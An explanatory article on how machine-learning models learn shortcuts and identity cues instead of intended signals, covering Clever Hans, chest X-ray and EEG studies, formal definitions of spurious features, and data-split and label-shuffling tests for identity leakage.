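# Detecting shortcut learning and identity leakage with explanation methods

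## How models come to rely on shortcuts and on who a person is

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, and machine-learning researchers now use his name for a model that gets right answers from the wrong cue. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse did it.

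Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the number card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% right in the trials where he could see the questioner and 6% right where he could not. He was responding to head movements that questioners made without meaning to. He started tapping when they bent forward a little to watch his hoof, and stopped when they jerked their heads very slightly upward as the count reached the number they expected.

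An earlier run with smaller blinders had nearly hidden the effect. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see anyone. Pfungst settled the question by giving the cue on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans stopped at 20. About 26 more trials like this had the same result.

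### Shortcuts and intended signals

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but that the designers did not intend the model to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

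The intended signal is the property of the input that the designers want the model to use for its prediction. For the X-rays, that would be the signs of disease in the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues built a simpler example, in which a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The intended signal was shape. But in the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so counting white pixels would have worked too. The network learned location. It passed an ordinary test on new pictures laid out in the same way, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes.

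Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right cue and location the wrong one. An ordinary test set doesn't show this either, because it comes from the same source as the training set and the same cues work in it. A model following any of the three rules could therefore score high. Deciding which cues are spurious requires a view of what the task is, which has to come from outside the data, and researchers hold competing standards for when a cue counts as spurious.

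The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes two ways shortcuts get into data. Some reflect correlations that exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a model that should classify birds by their bodies can do quite well by using the background. Other shortcuts come from how people collected the data, as when all the waterbird photographs carry one photographer's signature. Better sampling would remove the signature shortcut, but waterbirds would still appear more often near water.

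Collecting more data or deleting the cue may not remove a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large data sets still contain systematic biases, so adding more data of the same kind leaves most shortcuts in place. Deleting the cue can also fail. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

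### Why training favours the shortcut

Training adjusts a model so as to lower its average error on the training examples. In the notation of Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

where *f(x)* is the model's output for input *x*, *y* is the label and *ℓ* is the penalty for a mismatch between them. The formula has no term for how the model arrived at its output. Any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether or not anybody wanted it.

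Suppose that 950 of 1,000 bird photographs show the bird against its usual background. A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. It is wrong on all of the other 50, but they have little effect on the average loss. Ye and colleagues therefore also consider the worst-group loss, which is the highest loss on any group of examples, where a group is a combination of label and background. Ordinary training minimizes only the average loss, so it can produce a model with a low average loss and a very high worst-group loss.

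Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, makes this worse. Geirhos and colleagues note that it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. This happens because the gradient, which training uses to update the model, shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable. For an example whose correct class has probability *p*, the gradient on that class's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Once the background has brought *p* up to 0.99, this gradient is a hundredth of what it would be at *p* = 0, so the photograph does little to make the model learn about beaks or feet.

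This explains why a network stops at the first cue that works well enough, but not which cue comes first. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, showed that it is often not the most reliable one. They separate two properties of a cue, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, so a cue with predictivity 0.9 points to the right class nine times in ten. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. A cue may be more available because it is larger or repeated, or because extracting it takes less computation.

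One experiment used images that each contained a circle and a square at random positions. The colour of each shape indicated the class with a reliability that the experimenters could set. The circle was the shortcut, and the square was the cue that the model ought to use. The experimenters trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and measured how far its decisions followed the circle rather than the square, compared with those of a statistically optimal classifier. They needed this comparison because even an optimal classifier would make some use of the circle if its colour carried information. When both shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle covered four times the square's area, the network over-relied on the circle even when it was less predictive than the square.

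Hermann and colleagues also worked out a theory for very wide networks with two layers. In it, a cue's availability, *a*, is the factor that scales the cue up, and *μ* is a number that rises with the cue's predictivity. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the model is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product *aμ*. A cue that is right 85% of the time therefore influences the model more than one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is only about 1.24 times as large. Purely linear networks show no such effect. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The experiments agree on the direction, since linear models were nearly unbiased and the bias of nonlinear models grew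 with depth.

The same thing happens with photographs. The team trained ResNet-18 on bird pictures in which the bird was 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background dropped much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, cutting patches out of it or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

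Outside such experiments, the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that raising the correlation between a shortcut and the true label also raised the shortcut's measured availability. Ease of learning is probably not the only reason models rely on shortcuts. The 2024 survey cites work in which models adopted a shortcut that was not inherently easier to learn, and other work in which the relevant features were noisier than the shortcut, making the shortcut the better predictor on that data. Anyone checking a model therefore has to examine the model itself, because correlations between cues and labels are not enough to determine which cue it uses.

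### Why identity is such a good shortcut

Identity leakage occurs when a model predicts the label from features that identify an individual. For example, a phone app might record the voices of a few hundred volunteers, some with Parkinson's disease, every day for months. A model trained on these recordings to detect the disease could learn to recognise the volunteers instead.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, call this identity confounding and describe it as a model learning the easier task of recognising people instead of the harder task of detecting disease. Each subject either has the disease or does not, so all of that subject's records carry the same label. If *s(x)* is the subject who produced record *x*, then the label is *g(s(x))*, where *g* is a list of who is ill. A model that recognises people can therefore get the label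 from identity alone. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the predictivity of identity is at least the accuracy with which the model tells people apart, which can be close to 1 for people already on the list. Signs of the disease may be less predictive, because they can be faint or absent from some of a patient's recordings.

Identity is also often easy for a model to pick up. Using synthetic data, Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed that a model can learn it just because subjects differ in the average or spread of their measurements, or because successive records of one person resemble each other.

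Brain recordings are a strong example of identity leakage. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people from the internal output of a network that processed EEG recordings for a different task. A simple linear classifier picked the right person out of 15 in 48% of cases, where guessing would be right in under 7%. When the experimenters shuffled the names, accuracy fell to chance. The test recordings came from different sessions than the training ones, so the classifier must have used something about each person that lasted between sessions, rather than matching neighbouring seconds of one recording.

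### Two routes from identity to a good score

In the simpler case, the same people appear in both the training and the test data. This happens when researchers assign individual records to the two sets at random (a record-wise split) instead of keeping all of a person's records in one set (a subject-wise split). The model then identifies the person from a test record and outputs the label it learned for them in training.

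Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, give an example from a public data set on chronic stress, with 70 EEG recordings from 17 people, 14 of whom have the same label in every recording. An earlier evaluation let the same people appear in both the training and test data and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.90. Lin and colleagues instead put each person in only one of the two sets. They tested three EEG foundation models, which are large networks first trained on many unlabelled recordings. The models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than chance.

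The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because 0.90 was the best result from four random splits and the worst was 0.67. Different teams also ran the two evaluations, using different procedures. Still, 0.67 is well above what any of the three models scored on people who were not in its training data.

Splitting the data by person prevents a model from recognizing people in the test set and recalling their labels, because it never saw them in training. However, some stable personal traits may still correlate with the label in a particular cohort for reasons unrelated to the condition. The model then learns that people with those traits tend to be stressed, and this also works on the held-out people because they belong to the same cohort.

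In a small cohort, such a coincidence is likely. If 14 people have fixed labels, and each person has each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no traits with a probability of one half, the chance that at least one trait matches the label, or its exact opposite, in 12 or more of the 14 people is about 73%. This figure is only a rough guide, because a network can pick from far more than 100 features in an EEG, and those features are not independent of each other.

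Lin and colleagues conclude that a high score on held-out people has at least three possible explanations. The model may have found a real marker of the condition, personal traits that happen to accompany the label, or a mixture of the two that the final classifier cannot separate. They call this ambiguity the Identity Trap, and a subject-wise split does not resolve it.

Recording each person under both labels can help. In one of the other data sets Lin and colleagues used, 36 people each contributed one recording at rest and another while doing mental arithmetic, so knowing who someone is gives no information about which label is right. They recommend this design wherever the condition allows it. It may be possible for stress but not for Alzheimer's disease, where they advise looking for physiological evidence from outside the model.

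### Other things that go by the name of leakage

In machine learning generally, leakage means that a model was trained with information that will not be available when it is deployed. Having the same subjects in the training and test data is one example. Two narrower uses of the word are easy to confuse with identity leakage.

Identity leakage can be a privacy problem. Companies and laboratories may release embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs, in place of the raw recordings. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) examined the embeddings of three EEG models and found that an attacker could recover features of the original signal's frequency spectrum, even for people who had played no part in building the attack. The attacker could also link an embedding to a particular person, but only if they already held reference data that included that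 person. A network can expose people in this way without using their identity to predict anything, and a diagnostic model that relies entirely on identity may never release an embedding. The 48% result on EEG sessions shows that identity information was present, but not that any prediction depended on it.

The other use concerns explanations that give away the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied methods that highlight the parts of an input that matter for a chosen class. These methods tend to give low ranks to features that count against that class. In their example, a hospital note reads "pt denies chest pain". The full note might put the patient's risk of readmission at 55%, but if the highlighting leaves out the word "denies", the risk appears to be 80%. They proved that when the chosen class is the true label, the highlighted features can predict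 the label better than the whole input does, which is possible only if the choice of features itself carries information about the label. Highlighting for the model's predicted class avoids this on average, but it can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

Tests that compare explanation methods can also have shortcuts that make their results misleading. One such test scores an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict a model's output, and some researchers now use a large language model as the reader. They replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to keep the reader from solving the task on its own. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) added a dummy explanation that only named the class, for example by attaching "surgeon" to Class_0. It beat every genuine concept-based method they tested, even though it contained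 no information about how the model worked.

### The main kinds of explanation

Researchers look for shortcuts with tools such as attribution methods, which give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the model's output. Jethani and colleagues describe some methods that remove parts of the input and record what changes, and others that use gradients to calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input. For the pneumonia detector, large numbers on the metal token and small ones on the lungs would be a reason to suspect a shortcut.

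Concept tests work with concepts a person can name, such as "metal token", rather than single pixels. They look for a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, then check whether that pattern affects the prediction.

Explanation methods can also rank the training examples by how much each one contributed to a given prediction. If the top-ranked scans come from the same hospital but don't share a disease, the model is probably using the hospital as a cue. If they all come from the patient whose scan is being tested, the model may be recognising the patient.

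A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as which hospital or person the data came from. The EEG result with 15 people came from a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A counterfactual is a version of an input with one property changed and the rest kept as far as possible. Someone paints out the token, runs the scan through the model again and compares the two outputs. Pfungst did much the same when he stayed bent past 13, which changed the cue but not the question. Painting out a token is easy, but it is much harder to say what an EEG would have looked like if it had come from someone else.

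## Stating what the model is supposed to learn

Suppose the attribution map of a chest X-ray model has large values over the breast tissue. The model may have inferred the patient's sex, which would help it if the disease is more common in one sex. The map can't show whether this is a fault, because that depends on what the model is meant to do. Using sex could be reasonable if the model estimates a patient's overall risk, but not if it should report only what the lungs look like.

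An explanation can also fit more than one account of what the model is doing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has to choose a gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. It chooses the masculine, and researchers trace the choice to one neuron. If all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is guessing gender from a job, which looks like bias, whereas a neuron that stands for "male" only passes on the person's gender. To tell which it is, researchers need inputs that contain one without the other, such as sentences about female doctors.

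Lee and colleagues want claims about how a model works to be falsifiable, meaning that some test result could prove them wrong. The claim that a model learned the intended signal should be falsifiable too. Auditors who see the explanation before they choose a standard can nearly always find a reason to excuse or condemn the cue it reveals. They need to set the standard, and decide which results would count against the model, before they look at the explanation.

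### Four standards, applied to sex and scanner type

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on causality. Most used one or more of four other standards, often implicitly: generalizability (126 papers), relevance (104), harmfulness (80) and human-likeness (53).

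The standards can conflict over the same cue. For example, a model that detects cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on chest X-rays might use both the patient's sex and the type of scanner. The type of scanner is informative because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move.

Under the relevance standard, a model should use only cues that bear on the task. Scanner type fails this standard because it is not a property of the heart. Whether sex is relevant depends on what the label means. If it means "this heart looks enlarged", sex matters only for judging what size is normal. If it means "this patient probably has heart disease", sex may be relevant as a risk factor. Bell and Wang point out that judgements of relevance often come from the available labels. In their example, a photograph shows an angler holding up a tench. The data set has a label for the fish but none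 for the angler, so the angler counts as irrelevant.

Generalizability requires that a cue keep working on new data. The pneumonia detector with the metal token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which measured how well such cues generalize. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system and 1.2% of those from another. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing). A network trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems, but 0.815 at a third. The third had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885).

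Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which only the pneumonia rates of the two hospital systems differed. A tenfold difference improved the network's results on those systems but not on the third. Scanner type could likewise meet the standard inside the training hospitals and fail it elsewhere. Sex would meet it wherever the disease affects men and women in the same proportions as in the training data. No correlation holds in every conceivable data set, so the standard means little until researchers specify where the correlation must hold, and Bell and Wang found that they seldom do.

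Under the human-likeness standard, a model should use the cues that a person would use. The patient's sex could be an acceptable cue, because radiologists usually know it. Radiologists also consider the type of scanner, because portable X-rays tend to make the heart look larger than it is. But they use this information to correct for the heart's apparent size, so a model that treats a portable scan as a sign of illness isn't using the cue as they do. Bell and Wang mainly object to this standard because developers often want a system that outperforms people or avoids human biases.

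Harmfulness depends on who bears the errors, and whether an audit detects harm can depend on the measure it uses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared results for men and women in 117 chest X-ray models. In four of the data sets, no model had a significant sex difference in AUC, although the tests could miss small gaps. But when patients were compared within the same hospital, and in some analyses also at similar ages, more than 100 of the models had significantly different false-positive rates for the two sexes. A model can rank patients equally well within each sex and still score a larger share of healthy patients of one sex above a shared cut-off. These results show why an auditor should not judge harm by AUC alone, but they do not establish that the models used sex as a cue. Relying on scanner type can also cause harm if a seriously ill patient gets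 a low score because the X-ray came from a machine normally used for healthier people.

### Formal definitions of a shortcut

Researchers have tried to define shortcuts precisely, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is close to the relevance standard. It starts from the set of all input features, $F_{\text{input}}$, and a subset $F_{\text{relevant}}$ that solves the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any feature outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is spurious, however strong. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a correlation.

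This definition assumes that somebody has already chosen $F_{\text{relevant}}$. If the task were to sort birds by where they live, the background would be relevant and the bird's body would be the spurious cue. The definition also works best when each feature is clearly inside or outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$. Sex is hard to classify this way, because it might properly affect what counts as a normal heart, but a model might also improperly use it as a substitute for looking at the heart.

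*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead defines a spurious feature by comparing training with deployment. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, with *y* as the target:

$$\text{in training: } z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad \text{in deployment: } z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So during training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but it adds none once the model is in use. Applying this definition requires knowing where the model will be used. If waterbirds in deployment still appear mostly near water, the background still adds information and is not spurious under this definition, though it remains a shortcut under the other one.

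*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcuts in a way that covers attributes such as age, which can be a real cause of disease. The effect of such an attribute is a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and the user decides what "considerably" means. Under this definition, a cue that adds a lot of accuracy is not a shortcut even if it makes the model much less fair, so anyone using the definition needs a separate limit on harm.

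### Counterfactual invariance

Another approach is to ask what would happen if only the forbidden attribute changed. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write *Z* for the attribute and *X(z)* for the input that would have arisen if *Z* had been *z*, with everything else fixed. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, except in cases of zero probability,

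$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For example, a model might predict whether readers will find a product review helpful. If its designers decide that the reviewer's opinion (*Z*) should not matter, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" must not change the prediction. The designers again choose *Z*, and Veitch and colleagues call this choice a judgement specific to the problem.

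Nobody can take the X-ray that a male patient would have had as a woman, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on the direction of cause and effect. Disease changes an X-ray, so the label causes the input, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

For the heart model, this means that men and women with enlarged hearts should have the same distribution of scores, and so should men and women without them. The text of a review, by contrast, causes its helpfulness votes. In that case, if a hidden common cause also links *Z* to the label, the scores should have the same distribution for every value of *Z* across all reviews, whatever their label. The two conditions generally conflict. When Veitch and colleagues trained a model on reviews to satisfy the wrong condition, it became more sensitive to changes in the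 adjectives.

A model can satisfy the right condition and still not be invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) analyses a case with one binary attribute and one binary outcome. Suppose a model flags half of the men and half of the women. This could happen if nobody's result would change with their sex, but also if everybody's would, with each flagged man cleared as a woman and each cleared man flagged. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often the output would change.

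Full invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans showed that if every variable depends on the forbidden attribute, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are constant. Sex affects body size, the skeleton and soft tissue, so it may affect nearly everything on a chest X-ray. A strictly invariant detector could then have to give every patient the same score.

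A related difficulty arises when the attribute causes the disease. Veitch and colleagues' guarantee of good performance in new settings assumes that causal links stay fixed while non-causal ones, such as those created by data collection, may vary. In their model for labels that cause inputs, *Z* does not cause the label. If ageing raises the risk of a disease, that link will hold in other hospitals too, and a model that ignores age may lose accuracy everywhere. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives an example from outside medicine. Severe visual impairment, as a disability, is a protected attribute, but it seems fair to predict someone's accident rate partly from their ability to drive, which the impairment affects.

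Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, distinguishes two ways a model can depend on an attribute such as age or sex. Glaucoma, an eye disease, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A model might flag older-looking eyes because older people more often have glaucoma, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or the signs of glaucoma might partly resemble those of ageing, which is an overlap. The test pairs ill and healthy patients of the same age and sex, so that neither attribute predicts the diagnosis, and then removes age and sex from the model's internal features. If this lowers accuracy among all patients but not among the matched pairs, the model was using a shortcut. If it also lowers accuracy among the pairs, there is an overlap.

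Sharma counts any use of age as a risk factor as a shortcut, even a correct use. Brown and colleagues would allow some such uses, since they note that breast cancer is more common in women and that ignoring such facts may make a model clinically worse. The matching test cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept its result.

### Three hard cases

Some real physiological traits also identify the person, such as the 1/f background of an EEG, the gradual fall in power towards higher frequencies. A specification that calls the intended signal "brain activity" would not exclude such a trait. When each person can't be recorded under both labels, as with a lasting disease, the specification has to name a sign that clinicians can measure separately. Sharma did something like this with healthy eyes from a small glaucoma data set. The ten eyes with the highest glaucoma scores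 came from people 15 years older, on average, than the ten with the lowest. Yet the two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a standard measure of glaucoma damage to the optic disc. The scores apparently followed a trait related to age rather than glaucoma damage, although a comparison of ten eyes per group could easily miss a modest difference in the ratio.

A cue that will still be present in deployment is harder to reject, because it will keep improving the score. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC dropped to 0.67 on test patients matched for traits such as age and a recent fall, and to 0.52, no better than chance, after further matching on hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order. Much of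 this information would still be available to the model if the hospital used it.

The doctor often has the same information as the model and may count it a second time. Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture and that a recent fall triples the odds, which raises the probability to about 8%. If the model has already allowed for the fall and the doctor allows for it again, the estimate rises to about 22%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that combined the image and the data directly. This is a small loss in ranking, but AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are too high. A persistent cue may therefore be acceptable in a system that works alone but not in one that advises a doctor.

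The remaining case is a valid cue that people cannot see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could identify patients' race from chest X-rays. Clinicians cannot do this, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). Differences in build did not explain the result, since body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Networks can evidently extract information that experts miss, and some of it could be about disease.

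Radiologists cannot see some hip fractures on an X-ray, so doctors use MRI to find them. If a model flags such a fracture and MRI confirms it, the result is useful but would fail the human-likeness standard. One confirmed case could still be a lucky guess based on the scanner type. A better test is whether the model separates MRI-confirmed fractures from healthy hips among patients matched on every feature the auditors have forbidden it to use.

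### A specification for the heart model

The table shows what auditors could write down before examining a cardiomegaly detector. Its numerical limits are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own based on how many patients it can test and how serious each kind of error is.

| Item | Commitment made before the audit |
|---|---|
| Task | Report whether the heart is enlarged on a frontal chest X-ray. A doctor will combine the score with the patient's history. |
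| Population of use | Adults at hospitals A, B and C, on fixed and portable scanners. Hospital C supplied no training data. |
| Intended signal | The size and outline of the heart relative to the chest. |
| Forbidden cues | Hospital, ward, scanner type and printed markers as signs of illness; age and sex as risk factors. The model may use scanner type, age and sex to judge what heart size is normal. |
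| Results that count for the model | AUC falls by less than 0.03 on ill and healthy patients matched for age, sex, hospital and scanner, and by less than 0.03 at hospital C. Men and women differ by less than 2 percentage points in false positives and in missed cases. |
| Results that count against it | Any of those differences exceeds its limit. Painting out a marker changes the diagnosis. Removing age and sex from the features lowers AUC among all patients, but not among matched pairs. |
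| Results that decide nothing alone | An attribution map with large numbers on the heart, or a probe that can read sex from the features. |

The model must not use age and sex as risk factors because the doctor already knows both. Large attribution values on the heart don't show whether the model is measuring the heart or using its shape to infer age or sex. The limits must also be large enough to measure. Sharma's removal test could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.005 AUC.

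Sharma's results for cardiomegaly show how an incomplete list of forbidden cues can mislead an auditor. The test used simple classifiers built on the features of three image models, from which a probe could predict sex with an AUC above 0.99. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC for cardiomegaly in all three. After matching on age alone, removing them still lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.008 more than removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and this excess appeared in at least 18 of 20 repeated matchings for every model. An auditor who had listed age but not sex could have mistaken the excess for an overlap with real biology. When Sharma also matched on sex, the excess was within 0.001 of zero. By the specification above, all three classifiers fail on age and sex. Sharma did not match on hospital or scanner, so whether the classifiers also use those forbidden cues is unknown.

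## Testing for identity leakage with data splits and shuffled labels

Two checks can show whether a model has identity leakage, and they are worth running before computing any explanations. They require only the data, a list of who each record came from, and time to retrain the model. One compares the model's scores under a record-wise split and a subject-wise split. The other trains the model on labels shuffled between people.

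### Splitting by record and by subject

Suppose a study has many recordings from each of 10 people with a disease and 10 without it. The recordings contain no trace of the disease, but a model recognises the person behind 90% of the test records. It takes each remaining record for one of the other 19 people at random. Nine of those 19 have the same label as the right person, so even a mistaken identity gives the right diagnosis 9 times in 19. Under a record-wise split, the accuracy is

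$$0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{9}{19} \approx 0.95.$$

Under a subject-wise split with equal numbers of cases and controls in training, the training set has no records from the test subjects for the model to match, so its accuracy is 0.5. Under the record-wise split, a model that matched only half of the records to the right person would still score a misleading 0.74.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give a smaller example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records. If a model has been trained on nine of someone's records, it can diagnose the tenth with certainty, because nobody else walks at that speed. But it has no good way to diagnose a new person, because patients and healthy people alternate in order of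 speed.

Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people to test which split gives the better estimate of a model's error. They measured each model's true error on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate came close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap was widest in small groups and narrowed as they grew, since people are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

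A similar gap appeared when a model used real phone data from 30 people to identify whether they were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or climbing up or down stairs. The subject-wise error was 27% with only two people and fell to about 7% when the model trained on 29 people and was tested on the last. The record-wise error was about 2% regardless of the number of people. Everyone did all six activities, so knowing who someone was did not reveal the activity, but the model could still benefit from training on other recordings of that person climbing stairs.

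Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13.0% for subject-wise splits. These papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often, with a median of 9 citations for the record-wise papers and 10.5 for the others.

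The right split depends on how people will use the model. A model that diagnoses new patients needs a subject-wise test. A model that follows a known patient may legitimately learn that patient's habits, but its test records should be later than its training records. A random record-wise split fails here too, because it lets the model train on records from after the ones it is tested on.

### Shuffling labels between people

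A gap between the two scores does not prove that a model recognised people, because changing the split also changes what the model can learn from. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, avoid this problem with a permutation test. They keep the record-wise split and change only the labels:

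1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring who they came from.
2. Shuffle the labels between subjects, giving all of a subject's records the same new label.
3. Train a new model on the training records and their shuffled labels.
4. Compute its AUC on the test records, again using the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (1,000 in the paper) with the same split.

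The resulting AUCs form the null distribution, the range of scores to expect from a model that cannot have learned the disease. Suppose the shuffle relabels a patient, Anna, as a "control". Her new label is random, so signs of Parkinson's disease cannot help a model predict it. But her records have the same label in both the training and test sets, so a model that recognises her voice will classify her test records correctly.

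The null distribution therefore shows how much the model can achieve through identity. If it is centred near 0.5, recognising people hardly helps. If it is centred near 1, the model can score almost perfectly on meaningless labels. The researchers then look at where the AUC for the real labels falls. If it lies in the middle of the null distribution, there is no evidence that the model learned anything about the disease. If it lies far out in the upper tail, the model learned something that goes with the real labels as well. The p-value is the share of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels:

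$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with AUC}^* \ge \text{AUC}_{\text{real}}}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

In the example with 20 people, every shuffle leaves 10 cases and 10 controls, so the model's accuracy is about 0.95 each time. Because the recordings contain no trace of the disease, the real labels are effectively one more shuffle. The p-value can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it falls below 0.05 only about one time in 20.

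Moving the labels in blocks keeps the same label on all of a person's records, so recognising the person can still help the model predict it. A more familiar permutation test shuffles the label of every record separately, which gives each person's records a mixture of labels and makes recognising the person useless. As Chaibub Neto and colleagues explained in their earlier paper, a good result on that test means that the model learned the disease or the people, but doesn't show which.

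### Voice and tapping in the mPower study

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease did short tasks on their phones at home. They chose 11 male patients and 11 male controls, matched by age, who had each contributed at least 100 records. The participants recorded their voices in one task and tapped on the screen in the other.

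For voice, the earlier paper by Chaibub Neto and colleagues reports a median AUC of 0.954 for the shuffled labels and an AUC of 0.952 for the real ones. The model predicted the shuffled labels at least as well as it predicted Parkinson's disease in 58% of the shuffles. On its own, the AUC of 0.952 would have made the model look like an excellent diagnostic tool.

Tapping data could also be used to identify people, but only 1.4% of shuffles matched the real AUC, so the model had apparently learned something about the disease in addition to identity. The evidence was weaker under a subject-wise split (p = 0.055), though 22 people are very few for such a test.

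Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that voice recordings contain more personal detail than taps do. Some of this detail is physical, such as pitch, and some comes from the setting, such as background noise or the phone's distance from the mouth. Details of the setting can be just as distinctive if a person always records in the same room. The team did not test this explanation, and poor audio processing could also have hidden signs of the disease.

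A repeat analysis used more people, who each contributed fewer records. The null distributions moved down, as expected if individuals are harder to recognise in a larger group. The evidence that tapping reveals Parkinson's disease became clearer with 290 people, but the voice model, with 240 people, still showed no sign of recognising the disease under a subject-wise split.

The disease itself can shift the null distribution above 0.5. In one simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, the 13 cases differed from the 7 controls only through the disease, and the null distribution was still centred at 0.55. This happens because a shuffle rarely spreads the new labels evenly over the truly ill and the truly healthy. If most of the ill people happen to be labelled "control", signs of illness predict that label. A slight shift may therefore mean only that the disease makes some people look alike.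 This effect can't explain the mPower voice result, where the real labels gave the model no advantage.

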